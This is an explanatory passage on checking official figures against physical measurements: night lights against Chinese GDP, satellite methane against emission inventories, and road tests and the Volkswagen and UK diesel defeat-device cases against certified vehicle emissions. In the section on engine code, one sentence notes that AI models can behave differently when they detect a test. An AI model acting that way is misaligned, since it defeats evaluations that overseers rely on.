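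To check their indicators, Clark and colleagues used figures from outside China's statistical system. Between 2014 and 2018, official Chinese GDP explained essentially none of the movement in world commodity prices and 3 per cent of the movement in Japanese industrial production. The average of their four alternative indicators explained 43 and 35 per cent. This average was also more closely related to China's imports as recorded by the United States, Japan and the European Union, but that check is partly circular because they used the same import records to build one of the indicators. American industrial production had no clear relation to either official or alternative growth in the same month, and the relation they found at a three-month delay disappeared once they allowed for world demand. Foreign figures are also a weak check because a worldwide slump would lower Japanese and Chinese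 industrial output together, which could make an index heavy with industry look more accurate than it is. Clark and colleagues advise against relying on any single indicator.

A second physical measure would help if its errors had different causes from those in night lights. Nitrogen dioxide is one candidate, since engines, furnaces and power stations emit it and satellites can measure it during the day. Its errors come mostly from weather, chemistry and changes in fuel, so a street-lighting campaign that distorted the night-light series would barely affect it. But pollution controls can lower nitrogen dioxide without lowering output. If a government fitted filters to its power stations and reported its growth honestly, nitrogen dioxide readings would make the growth figure look too high.

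## Methane seen from aircraft and satellites as a check on reported emissions

Methane researchers can calibrate their instruments on metered releases of gas, whereas economists who estimate GDP from night light have to take their scale from some government's accounts. It is harder to estimate a total for a whole region or year from a few brief observations of a gas field. One common method starts from the reported emissions, so its results partly depend on them.

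Methane is the main component of natural gas and the second most important greenhouse gas after carbon dioxide. Under the Global Methane Pledge, 159 countries and the European Commission have promised to cut their combined methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. In *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025), a research brief from Harvard's Salata Institute on their satellite study, James East and colleagues argue that uncertain emission figures risk undermining confidence in such commitments.

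### How an inventory is built and what it misses

An inventory total is a sum of products,

E = N₁ · F₁ + N₂ · F₂ + …

where each N is an amount of activity, such as the number of valves in a field or the barrels of oil it produced. Each F is an emission factor, the average emission per unit of that activity. A field with 2,000 valves that leak 0.01 kilograms an hour each and 50 compressors that leak 4 kilograms each has a total of 220 kilograms an hour. Anyone with a list of the equipment can calculate this without visiting the field.

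The emission factors come from measurements of a sample of equipment, and a sample gives a poor average when a few items account for most of the total. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 leak 200, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. If researchers measure 50 sites picked at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will miss all ten big leaks. Their factor will then be 1 kilogram per site and the inventory total 1,000 kilograms, a third of the real figure. If they include one big leak, the factor will be almost 5 and the total will be two thirds too high. The average over many such studies would be right, but a single study is more likely to underestimate the factor than to overestimate it.

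According to *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), aerial surveys have found that intermittent emissions follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but make up much of the total. In *Assessing Methane Emissions from Shale Gas Production in China*, a few "super-emitters" produced 79.6 per cent of the methane. They tended to emit intermittently, so a short survey could easily miss them.

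Many of these large leaks come from malfunctions. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* compares measurements of whole production sites with the sum of routine emissions from their components. Routine emissions could not explain emissions from the highest-emitting sites, which accounted for about a third of the total. Possible causes include a valve that sticks open and lets gas into a tank, which then vents it. An emission factor for a properly working tank leaves this gas out.

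Inventories can also be wrong because they use poor emission factors for ordinary equipment. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production* rebuilt the American inventory for oil and gas production from component-level data. It put 2015 methane emissions at 6.6 million tonnes, against 3.6 million in the inventory of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The rebuilt total was close to an estimate from measurements of whole sites, so an inventory does not have to be too low. Better factors can correct many errors, but sites still have to be monitored often enough to catch a stuck valve.

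### From infrared light to an emission rate

Methane absorbs infrared light, so sunlight reflected from the ground reaches an aircraft or satellite weaker at the wavelengths that methane absorbs. For a single wavelength the relation is

I = I₀ · exp(−σ · m · N),

where I is the light that arrives, I₀ the light that would arrive without methane, σ the absorption by one molecule, and N the number of methane molecules above each square metre of ground. The factor m allows for the length of the light's path. It equals 2 when the sun and the satellite are both directly overhead, because the light then crosses the air twice. Analysts fit many wavelengths at once to solve for N.

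They then divide N by the amount of dry air in the same column. The result is the average concentration between the ground and space, roughly 1,900 methane molecules per billion molecules of air (parts per billion, or ppb). Without this division, a valley would appear to have more methane than a mountain top because it has more air above it.

A plume shows up as extra methane downwind of its source. To convert it into an emission rate, analysts take a slice across the plume and multiply the extra methane in it by the wind speed:

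Q = U · ∫ ΔΩ dy.

Here Q is the emission rate, U the wind speed, ΔΩ the extra methane in kilograms per square metre, and y the distance across the plume. If the slice contains 1 kilogram of extra methane for each metre of the plume's length and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, then 3 kilograms pass every second, or 10.8 tonnes an hour. According to MethaneSAT (2026), the largest errors in its emission maps come from wind speed and direction and from the concentration measurements.

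An instrument's ability to detect the plume depends on the size of its pixels. If the plume in this example is 1 kilometre wide, it raises the column by about 175 ppb. In a pixel 7 kilometres wide, similar to those of the European satellite instrument TROPOMI, the same gas raises the average by only 25 ppb. A leak a tenth as large would add 2.5 ppb, less than TROPOMI's sensitivity of 5 to 10 ppb.

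### Which leaks each instrument can detect

No instrument combines a low detection limit with wide coverage and frequent visits.

| Instrument | What it can detect | Area covered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Regional excesses and very large leaks | Whole globe | Daily |
| MethaneSAT (March 2024 to June 2025) | Total emissions in cells of 4 by 4 km | 220 to 440 km wide | Occasional passes over chosen regions |
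| GHGSat (14 satellites) | Plumes from single sites, in pixels of about 25 m | Chosen sites | On request |
| Tanager-1 | Single sources, with a 90% chance at about 100 kg/h | Chosen areas | On request |
| MethaneAIR (on a jet) | Single sources above about 200 kg/h, and the dispersed total | About 10,000 km² per flight | Two-hour flights |
| Fixed and handheld ground instruments | From 0.1 kg/h for the most sensitive | One site or component | Continuous, if fixed |

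*Probabilities of Detection of Methane Plumes by Remote Sensing* (2026) treats detection as a probability rather than a sharp limit. That probability depends on the sensor, the observing conditions, the emission rate and the algorithm that picks the plume out of the image, so the same leak may be detected one day and missed another.

Leaks below the detection limit can add up to a large share of the total, although studies disagree about how large. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* reviews the evidence. One study, which used fixed monitors at 940 American production facilities, attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the methane to emissions below 100 kilograms an hour. Another, which used repeated flights over the New Mexico part of the Permian basin, the largest American oil field, attributed about half of the basin's emissions (37 to 73 per cent)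 to super-emitters. The two studies covered different places and equipment, so both may be right. A satellite that detects only large plumes therefore gives a minimum for a region's emissions, and another method is needed to estimate the rest.

### Tests with a known release

A metered release, also called a controlled release, can test analysts as well as instruments. In a blind test, the analysts submit their estimates without knowing the release rate. An analyst who knew that the rate was 300 kilograms an hour could choose whichever wind data gave an answer near 300. The crew can also include periods with no release to measure how often analysts report a leak that does not exist.

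Tests of methane measurement methods have had mixed results. The IEA describes a recent trial at five sites in which emissions estimates from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments differed by up to a factor of ten, depending on the sensor and the operating conditions. In a single-blind test of 12 survey technologies in 2025, infrared cameras reliably located small leaks from individual components, but standard infrared cameras don't measure how fast the gas is escaping.

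Because the crew knows the true rate, repeated releases can reveal a bias that averaging would not remove. If an aircraft's estimates of a 300-kilogram release average 330, analysts can reduce its later estimates accordingly. But a correction from a flat desert on a breezy morning may be wrong for a cluster of wells in still air. *Quantification Error Model for Aerial LiDAR Methane Emission Rate Estimates*, on a laser-based method, criticises earlier studies for summarising the errors from such tests with little regard to environmental conditions or the shape of the plume.

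Controlled releases also cannot test a regional total, because nobody can release hundreds of tonnes an hour across a whole basin, so researchers have to compare instruments with different weaknesses. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) compares satellite measurements of a landfill in Buenos Aires on 12 January 2024. GHGSat and the German satellite EnMAP passed within two minutes of each other, and the American instrument EMIT followed about four hours later. The paper could not rule out a real change in emissions as the reason for a lower estimate, so only the comparison between GHGSat and EnMAP comes close to testing the instruments alone.

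Estimates of the share of gas lost in the Permian basin were similar from MethaneSAT (2.5 per cent in 2024–25) and MethaneAIR (2.4 per cent in 2023). This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instruments use similar optics and their teams overlap. Both teams also rely on the same model of how air moves, so an error in that model could bias both estimates in the same direction.

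### Regional totals and the pull of the reported figure

An inversion can include the thousands of leaks that are too small to appear as plumes. Analysts divide a region into cells and use weather data to calculate how much a tonne an hour from each cell would raise the methane at each point that the satellite observed. They then look for the emissions that best reproduce the observations. In simplified form,

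z = J · s + b,

where z is the list of observed concentrations, s the unknown emissions from the cells, J the table of effects that links them, and b the background. For MethaneSAT, Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, calculated J by tracing simulated air parcels backwards from each observation for up to 28 hours.

Gas from neighbouring cells mixes, so many different emission maps can fit the same observations almost equally well. To choose among them, analysts add a prior, which is a starting estimate with its own uncertainty. In their study of 161 countries, East and colleagues used the figures each country had reported to the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) as the prior, so that their results would read as corrections to the reports.

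For a single region with one satellite estimate, the method reduces to a weighted average:

estimate = reported + a · (satellite − reported), with a = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_s²).

Here σ_r is the uncertainty that the analysts assign to the reported figure, and σ_s is the uncertainty of the satellite estimate alone. The weight a, called the averaging kernel sensitivity, is 1 when the observations determine the answer completely and 0 when they contribute nothing. Suppose a country really emits 20 million tonnes and the satellite data alone would give exactly 20.

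| Sensitivity a | Estimate if the country reports 10 | Estimate if it reports 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

With a sensitivity of 0.5, a country that lowers its report from 10 to 5 also lowers the "independent" estimate by 2.5. Because the estimate is pulled toward the report, the gap between them is smaller than the satellite data alone would imply, and agreement is weak evidence that the report is accurate unless the sensitivity is high. The Salata Institute brief shows the sensitivity with each of its main national estimates. Indonesia is the world's second-largest coal producer, but few satellite observations of it were usable, and the inversion could not correct its low reported figure for coal methane. Satellites that automatically aim at gaps in the cloud may eventually help.

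Where the data were adequate, East and colleagues found that some national reports were too low and others too high. They estimated global methane emissions from human activity in 2023 at 375 million tonnes, 15 per cent above the total from national reports. Their figure includes 24 million tonnes from hydroelectric reservoirs, which countries generally leave out of their reports, so part of the excess may be a difference in scope. Their estimate for oil and gas was 32 per cent above the reported figure, but their estimate for coal was 24 per cent below, mostly because of China. The estimate was more than 50 per cent higher than the report in 44 countries and at least 23 per cent lower in about a quarter of countries. Governments that wanted to look clean would have little reason to overstate emissions, so crude emission factors probably explain many of the errors.

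Williams and colleagues estimated emissions from MethaneSAT data without using an inventory as a prior. Their inversion allowed each grid cell a broad range of non-negative emissions and relied on the precision of the measurements to locate the sources. The regional total is therefore independent of the reported figure, but the split between industries is not, because they divided the total between oil and gas, farming and other sources using the proportions in existing inventories, together with plumes from known sites. If the inventories for an area list 30 tonnes an hour from oil and gas and 20 from cattle, a measured total of 100 tonnes an hour becomes 60 from oil and gas and 40 from cattle. If the inventories had missed half of the oil and gas emissions, the correct split would be 75 and 25. Williams and colleagues also warn that wind errors can spread small amounts of false emissions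 across the map, and that the method mostly attributes these to farming.

### Measurements over American oil and gas fields

*US oil and gas system emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison. It combined about a million aerial measurements from 15 survey campaigns in six regions, which together produce 52 per cent of America's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. It used a simulation based on other measurements to estimate leaks too small for the aircraft to detect reliably. It estimated average emissions at 2.95 per cent of the gas produced (95 per cent interval 2.79 to 3.14). The EPA's estimate was 1.01 per cent, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

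Regional figures ranged widely around the average, from 0.75 to 9.63 per cent. In Stanford University's press release for the study, *Methane emissions from U.S. oil and gas operations cost the nation* (2024), Sherwin noted that the estimates for the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado were level with the EPA's or lower. He also told The Durango Herald that the team had not calculated a national average, so the study does not show that the whole American industry emits three times the official figure. The interval is probably too narrow, since it extends only about 6 per cent either side of the average, whereas Williams and colleagues allow 20 per cent for errors in the weather data alone. The team later prepared a correction, with replication files in *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*. The figures here are from the paper's abstract.

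The aircraft flew in daytime and measured each site only briefly, so their measurements have to be scaled up to estimate a year's emissions. GHGSat's data suggest that oil and gas sites emit detectable plumes about 15 per cent of the time. Suppose 1,000 sites each emit 1,000 kilograms an hour for 15 per cent of the year. A survey at a random moment will find about 150 of them emitting, for a total of 150 tonnes an hour, which is the correct yearly average. But it will measure either 1,000 kilograms an hour or nothing at any one site, where the average is 150. Brief surveys are therefore much better for regions than for single sites, provided that their timing is unrelated to when the sites leak. Daytime flights would overestimate the yearly total if crews did most of the maintenance that releases methane by day. However, Sherwin said in Eos that the true emissions were probably higher than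 the study's figure, because the team had made conservative assumptions about small leaks.

MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, surveyed 12 basins that produce 70 per cent of the country's onshore oil and gas, using MethaneAIR on more than 30 flights between June and October 2023. They quantified the largest plumes separately and used an inversion for the rest. They put methane emissions from oil and gas at about 8 million tonnes a year, or 1.6 per cent of gas production, and describe the total as about five times the EPA's figure.

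MacKay's study found a lower loss rate than Sherwin's but a bigger gap with the EPA, which is possible only because the two teams compared their results with different official figures. Sherwin's team used a national rate of about 1 per cent, while MacKay's used a version of the EPA inventory that spreads the 2020 national total over a map.

| Study | What it covers | Measured emissions relative to the official figure |
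|---|---|---|
| Earlier study led by the Environmental Defense Fund | American oil and gas system | 1.6 |
| East and colleagues | American oil and gas, 2023 | 1.6 |
| Sherwin and colleagues | Six producing regions | 3 |
| Williams and colleagues | Oil and gas in the Permian basin | 4 |
| MacKay and colleagues | Twelve producing basins | 5 |

The first row comes from Stanford University's *U.S. oil and gas methane emissions are 60 percent higher*, which reports a leak rate of 2.3 per cent against the EPA's 1.4. In East's study, the United States reported 8.5 million tonnes from oil and gas, while the inversion gave 13.2 million. If 8 million tonnes is five times the mapped inventory's figure for MacKay's 12 basins, the inventory assigns only about 1.6 million tonnes to regions with 70 per cent of production. Pipelines and processing plants elsewhere explain some of the difference between that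 figure and the reported national total, and the years do not match. But part of the fivefold gap probably comes from how the EPA's national total is spread over the map, not from the total itself. There is strong evidence that the American total is too low, but a factor of about 1.5 is better supported for the whole country than a factor of 5.

Physical measurements of the same place can also disagree. Sherwin's team estimated that the New Mexico part of the Permian basin lost nearly 10 per cent of the gas it produced in 2019. Williams and colleagues cite a TROPOMI-based estimate of 4.5 per cent for New Mexico in the same year, falling to 2.1 per cent by 2023. The areas and definitions may differ, but a twofold disagreement is large compared with the studies' published uncertainty intervals.

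### MethaneSAT's global assessment

MethaneSAT lost contact with the ground in June 2025, after about a year of measurements. In February 2026, its team published an assessment of 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. The team reported emissions 50 per cent higher overall than in the EPA inventory and EDGAR, a global database that researchers at the European Commission compile from activity data and emission factors. EDGAR is not a government's own report, so outside the United States the assessment mainly tests the inventory method and is weaker evidence about the honesty of particular governments.

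The 50 per cent average combines two opposite errors. Emissions were three times the inventory figures in basins where gas provides at least 20 per cent of the energy produced, and 30 per cent below them in basins where oil dominates. These results are consistent with the average if the gas-rich basins account for about 35 per cent of the inventory total, since 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 0.7 is about 1.5. Raising every basin's figure by 50 per cent would therefore make the figures for the oil basins less accurate.

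Rob Jackson, a Stanford scientist who was not involved in the assessment, raised several objections to it in Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. It had not been peer reviewed, and it gave a single emission intensity for each basin without an uncertainty range. It also divided emissions by the gas that reached the market, which makes basins that sell little gas look worse. Jackson still considered the results consistent with earlier research. Steven Hamburg, who led the project, said the team had put speed first and that later papers would include ranges.

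The paper by Williams and colleagues gives ranges for six regions, covered by 33 satellite images taken between May 2024 and May 2025. It also shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Region | Total methane, tonnes an hour (95% interval) | Oil and gas methane as % of marketed gas | Oil and gas methane, kg per gigajoule of oil and gas sold | Comparison with inventories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
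| Permian (US) | 454 (351–563) | 2.6 | 0.16 | Oil and gas 4 times EPA |
| Eagle Ford (US and Mexico) | 114 (83–149) | 2.4 | 0.21 | Oil and gas 4 times EPA |
| San Joaquin (US) | 127 (95–162) | 12.1 | 0.42 | Oil and gas 2 times EPA |
| Amu Darya (mostly Turkmenistan) | 188 (141–239) | 2.9 | 0.40 | Total more than 5 times EDGAR |
| Amu Darya (mostly Uzbekistan) | 192 (146–242) | 3.7 | 0.51 | Oil and gas similar to EDGAR |
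| Zagros (Iran and Iraq) | 251 (189–321) | 18.6 | 0.16 | Similar to or below EDGAR in most districts |

The Zagros region has the highest emissions in the table relative to the gas it sells, but ties for the lowest relative to all the energy it sells. Most of that energy is oil, and much less gas reaches the market. A gas buyer may care about the first measure, while someone comparing the climate effects of different fuels may prefer the second.

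The Permian result set off a public dispute about dates. Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field* compared MethaneSAT's 410 tonnes an hour from oil and gas with the EPA's 104. The agency replied that MethaneSAT's measurement period does not overlap with any published EPA data. This is a fair objection to the exact ratio, since the EPA map dates from 2020 and Williams and colleagues found higher emissions than most satellite studies of 2019 and 2020. But emissions would have had to quadruple in four years for the dates to explain the whole gap, and the aerial surveys had already found very large losses in part of the basin in 2019. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has asked eight companies for their own emissions estimates and measurement methods.

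The satellite's ownership is another reason for caution. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which campaigns for tighter limits on methane, owned the $88 million MethaneSAT, and the assessment argues for broader efforts to cut emissions. The basin paper declares no competing interests, although MacKay's paper lists Williams and several of the same colleagues as affiliated with EDF. EDF was also one of many funders of Sherwin's aerial study. No oil company could alter the measurements, but they did not come from a fully disinterested source. The worry is smaller because MethaneSAT's concentration and emission data are public, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis, and because the team also published results that do not help a campaign, such as the lower emissions in oil basins. The inversion by East and colleagues, which used a different satellite and a different model of the air, also found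 American oil and gas emissions well above the official figure.

### Landfills, cities and single sites

Reported figures are too low in cities as well as in oil and gas fields. ABC News' *Methane emissions from US urban areas 'widely' underestimated, satellite observations suggest* (2026) covers a paper in *Science* by Xiaolin Wang and colleagues, who used TROPOMI data on 12 large American urban areas. Their main estimate of emissions was 80 per cent higher than the EPA's inventory. Wang, who also worked on East's study, identified landfills as a key reason, because their gas-collection systems often capture less than expected.

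A small error in the assumed capture rate can cause a large error in reported emissions. Suppose a landfill produces 100 tonnes of methane and its inventory assumes that pipes collect 75, leaving 25 to escape. If the pipes collect only 55, 45 tonnes escape, 80 per cent more than reported. Robert Howarth of Cornell University told ABC News that the EPA often relies on figures from industry without independent verification.

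The largest set of results for single sites comes from GHGSat, a company that sells satellite monitoring. According to the IEA, GHGSat has attributed 8.3 million tonnes of methane to more than 3,000 oil, gas and coal sites. East's estimates imply that these industries emit about 81 million tonnes a year, so these sites account for about a tenth of the total at most. The data are more useful for showing which sites need repair than for checking a national inventory. In one study, coal sites were emitting 47 per cent of the time, against about 15 per cent for oil and gas sites, so finding no plume on a single pass over an oil site shows very little about its emissions.

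### The rules behind the reported figures

Members of the UNFCCC must include methane in their national inventories, but in March 2026 the latest EPA inventory ended at 2022, according to ABC News. Until the EPA publishes later figures, its objection that MethaneSAT's dates do not match its own will apply to new measurements too. The Trump administration has also delayed and repealed federal limits on methane from oil and gas. Repealing a limit does not by itself end a duty to report, but it gives companies one less reason to measure carefully.

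European policy is moving towards measuring methane emissions. Inside Climate News reports that the European Union and Japan, the largest importers of liquefied natural gas, are introducing rules that could impose fees on gas with higher methane emissions. If those fees depend on exporters' own figures, exporters will have a financial incentive to report low emissions, and buyers and regulators will have more reason to pay for an independent check.

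## Road measurements as a check on certified vehicle emissions

A car's certified emission figure comes from a physical measurement, in which instruments analyse the exhaust while the car runs. Governments and gas companies, by contrast, calculate their figures from records. But carmakers know the test procedure years ahead, down to the speed the car must reach in each second, so a car that is clean in the laboratory may be much dirtier on the road.

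### The test cycle and how software recognises it

In a certification test, which Europeans call type approval, a technician places the car's driven wheels on rollers that resist them as a road and the air would. A driver follows a line of changing speeds on a screen, called the test cycle, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) lasted 1,180 seconds, covered 11 kilometres and never exceeded 120 kilometres an hour. Between 2017 and 2020 Europe replaced it with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which takes 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and includes harder acceleration.

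A fixed cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly, because differences in the results come from the cars rather than the drivers or the weather. It also makes the test easy for a car's software to recognise. A modern engine's computer receives data on the car's speed, the steering angle, the air pressure and the time since the engine started. On the rollers, the wheels turn for 20 minutes while the steering wheel stays still and the distance covered at each moment matches a published table, which almost never happens on a road.

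Diesel makers had a reason to look for signs that a car was being tested. Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog, and every way of reducing them has drawbacks. Sending exhaust back through the engine can increase soot. A catalyst that traps NOx needs extra fuel to clean it, and a catalyst that breaks NOx down uses a urea solution that has to be refilled. Software that runs these systems fully only during the test saves fuel and urea and reduces wear.

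### From a road study to Volkswagen's admission

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that advises regulators, had seen high NOx emissions from diesel cars on European roads. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure cars built for the stricter American limits, which it expected to be cleaner. The university's team used a portable emission measurement system (PEMS), a set of gas analysers that rides in the car, with a flow meter on the exhaust pipe and a satellite receiver for speed and position. The calculation is

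E = (1/D) · ∫ c(t) · q(t) dt,

where c is the mass of NOx in each cubic metre of exhaust, q the flow of exhaust in cubic metres a second, and D the distance driven. An engine that gives off 0.03 cubic metres of exhaust a second, with 0.4 grams of NOx in each cubic metre, emits 12 milligrams a second. At 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), this comes to 600 milligrams per kilometre.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars on five Californian routes for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The routes covered motorway driving, city traffic in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb and descent in the hills. The American limit was 43 milligrams per kilometre. The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the second 5 to 20 times. The second car also averaged about six times the limit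 on a drive of about 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Yet both cars met the limit when the state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), ran them through the standard cycle in its laboratory.

The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit on the same roads, except in the hills. This made it hard to blame the first two cars' results on the instrument, the routes or an impossible standard. The paper did not name the makers, but the first two cars were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat.

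The gap could still have come from a fault, and Volkswagen offered technical explanations. In December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. CARB then retested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. To find out why, its engineers repeatedly ran one phase of the standard test cycle. NOx rose as the test went on, although a working system should have kept it down. CARB and the EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results, and on 3 September 2015 it admitted to the defeat device. Two weeks later, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars in the United States, which it said emitted NOx at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen then said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

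The manufacturer confessed 16 months after the gap between road and certified emissions was published. The road measurements gave regulators a reason to investigate, but the manufacturer confessed only when they withheld permission to sell cars.

### What the engine code did

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues examined copies of the software that runs diesel engines and traced which conditions switched the emission controls from one mode to another. In Volkswagen's cars, the program compared the distance covered since the start with stored curves that matched official test cycles. Each pair of curves formed a corridor, and the program kept the emission controls in their clean mode while the car stayed inside any corridor.

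In a simplified version, the program compares the distance driven with the time elapsed. On the NEDC, a car has covered about 1 kilometre after 195 seconds and 4 kilometres after 780. A commuter who has covered 2 kilometres after 195 seconds can't be on the cycle, so the program can switch to road mode. A regulator who repeats a phase or reorders the cycle also takes the car outside the range of distances programmed for the test.

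The same researchers found a cruder method in a Fiat 500X. Its software reduced the cleaning of the NOx trap 1,600 seconds after the engine started, whatever the car was doing, while the NEDC test lasted only 1,180 seconds. They also examined about 900 program files spanning eight years and detected a potential defeat device in more than 400.

A program written by engineers is unusually easy to interpret in this way. AI models that behave differently when they detect a test contain no comparable list of stored curves.

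### Real-driving tests and what they leave predictable

Europe responded by requiring cars to pass a real-driving emissions (RDE) test, which uses portable instruments. The requirement has applied to new types of car since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2019. The car drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, with roughly equal shares of urban, rural and motorway driving. The limit for NOx from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the first version of the rule allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. Lawmakers later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1, or 114 and 88 milligrams.

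Traffic makes each RDE trip different, so software cannot recognize the test by matching it to a stored speed curve, as Volkswagen's did. But the published rules still specify the trip's duration, its mix of roads and the ranges of temperature, altitude and speed. A maker could tune its emission controls to work well within those limits and poorly outside them. Testers also usually mount equipment on the back of the car and plug a logger into its diagnostic port, and software could detect the logger. The maker arranges the trip for type approval but has less control over later checks on cars already in use.

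### Measuring exhaust from the roadside

A remote sensor needs no contact with the car. It shines infrared and ultraviolet light across a lane, measures how much of the light the exhaust plume absorbs, and photographs the number plate so that analysts can look up the model. Nobody knows how far the plume has spread, but NOx and carbon dioxide (CO₂) spread together, so their ratio stays the same. Analysts convert it into emissions per kilometre:

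NOx per km = (NOx / CO₂ in the plume) × CO₂ per km.

If the plume has 4 milligrams of NOx for each gram of CO₂ and the car emits 150 grams of CO₂ per kilometre, it emits 600 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The sensor does not measure CO₂ per kilometre, so analysts often start from the certified value and correct it for real driving. If they used a certified value of 120 grams without correction, they would get 480 milligrams of NOx. An error in the certified CO₂ value may therefore distort the roadside NOx estimate, although in this example the estimate would still be six times the European limit.

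Bernard, Tietge and colleagues (2018), in *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data*, combined about 700,000 readings from European roadsides and found diesel cars well above their NOx limits. A reading takes less than a second, so it reveals little about a single car. Thousands of readings of one engine type are much more informative, and they come from cars that the maker neither chose nor prepared. A car has no obvious way to detect the sensor. The sites are more predictable, because the method works best where cars pass one at a time with the engine under load, such as on a gentle slope in a town. The readings can therefore easily miss motorway driving and cold engines.

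### The other carmakers in court

Road tests found that many other makes of diesel car also emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Whether that was illegal depends on what counts as a defeat device, and courts have disagreed. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the term covers software that keeps a car within emissions limits only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres of altitude. Such software can pass a test without recognising it, because test conditions fall within those ranges.

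On 10 July 2026, London's High Court took a much narrower view of what counts as a defeat device, in a case that about 1.6 million vehicle owners had brought against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault, Nissan and other makers. The trial examined sample vehicles built between 2012 and 2017. According to the press summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the court held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does. Proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. The two sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory.

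The court upheld two of the owners' 38 allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents the owners, says that these two affected 3 of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. The Mercedes device controlled coolant temperature, and an update had removed it by December 2015. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge, Sara Cockerill, found that this device did not reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls. Whether a car has an unlawful device under her definition therefore does not determine whether it is much dirtier on the road. The High Court said that under a broader definition it would have found defeat devices in cars from each of the lead manufacturers.

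The court held that claimants would usually need test data as well as analysis on paper to show a loss of effectiveness. But it found the test data hard to interpret, and none of the methods for isolating the effect of one software setting on NOx entirely satisfied it. A portable instrument measures the total NOx leaving the exhaust pipe. To attribute part of that total to one setting, engineers have to run the car with and without that setting while everything else stays the same, which is difficult on a road.

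Both sides may still appeal. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) said in July that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering it. The judge refused the owners permission on 8 October, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so they must apply directly to the Court of Appeal. Their lawyers say they will, in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports their main argument, that the judge confined the ban to test-recognition devices like Volkswagen's. The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of the breaches it had found. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports Mercedes's position there, that the owners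 suffered no loss.

### Fuel use and the gap that needs no cheating

Certified CO₂ figures also differ from what cars emit on the road, but this can be explained without a defeat device. CO₂ comes directly from burning fuel, so a car emits less of it in any test that makes it burn less. Under the NEDC, makers could legally test a car without heavy optional extras, with the battery fully charged and the laboratory near the top of its permitted temperature range. Engineers also designed engines to be most efficient at the low speeds and loads of the test cycle.

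The gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions widened steadily. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in the ICCT report *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, put it at 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. By an earlier ICCT estimate, the change to the WLTP test cut the gap to about 8 per cent in 2018, but it has since grown again. This drift is legal, because makers follow the rules while the test results gradually become less representative of ordinary driving.

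The growing gap between certified and road emissions matters because the European Union sets each carmaker a target for the average certified CO₂ of the cars it sells. Díaz and her co-authors estimate that this average fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by only 15 per cent. Most of the reduction on the road came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with engines, the certified average fell by 16 per cent and the road average by 1 per cent.

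### On-board meters in eight million cars

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines in the European Union have had to carry an on-board meter that records fuel used and distance driven over the car's life. Garages read the data during repairs and maintenance, inspectors have read them at periodic inspections since 2023, and some cars send them wirelessly to the manufacturer. The European Commission received the first year's readings from manufacturers and published its first results in March 2024. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20 per cent more CO₂ than their certified values. Plug-in hybrids, which combine an engine with a battery that can be charged from a socket, emitted about three and a half times their certified values.

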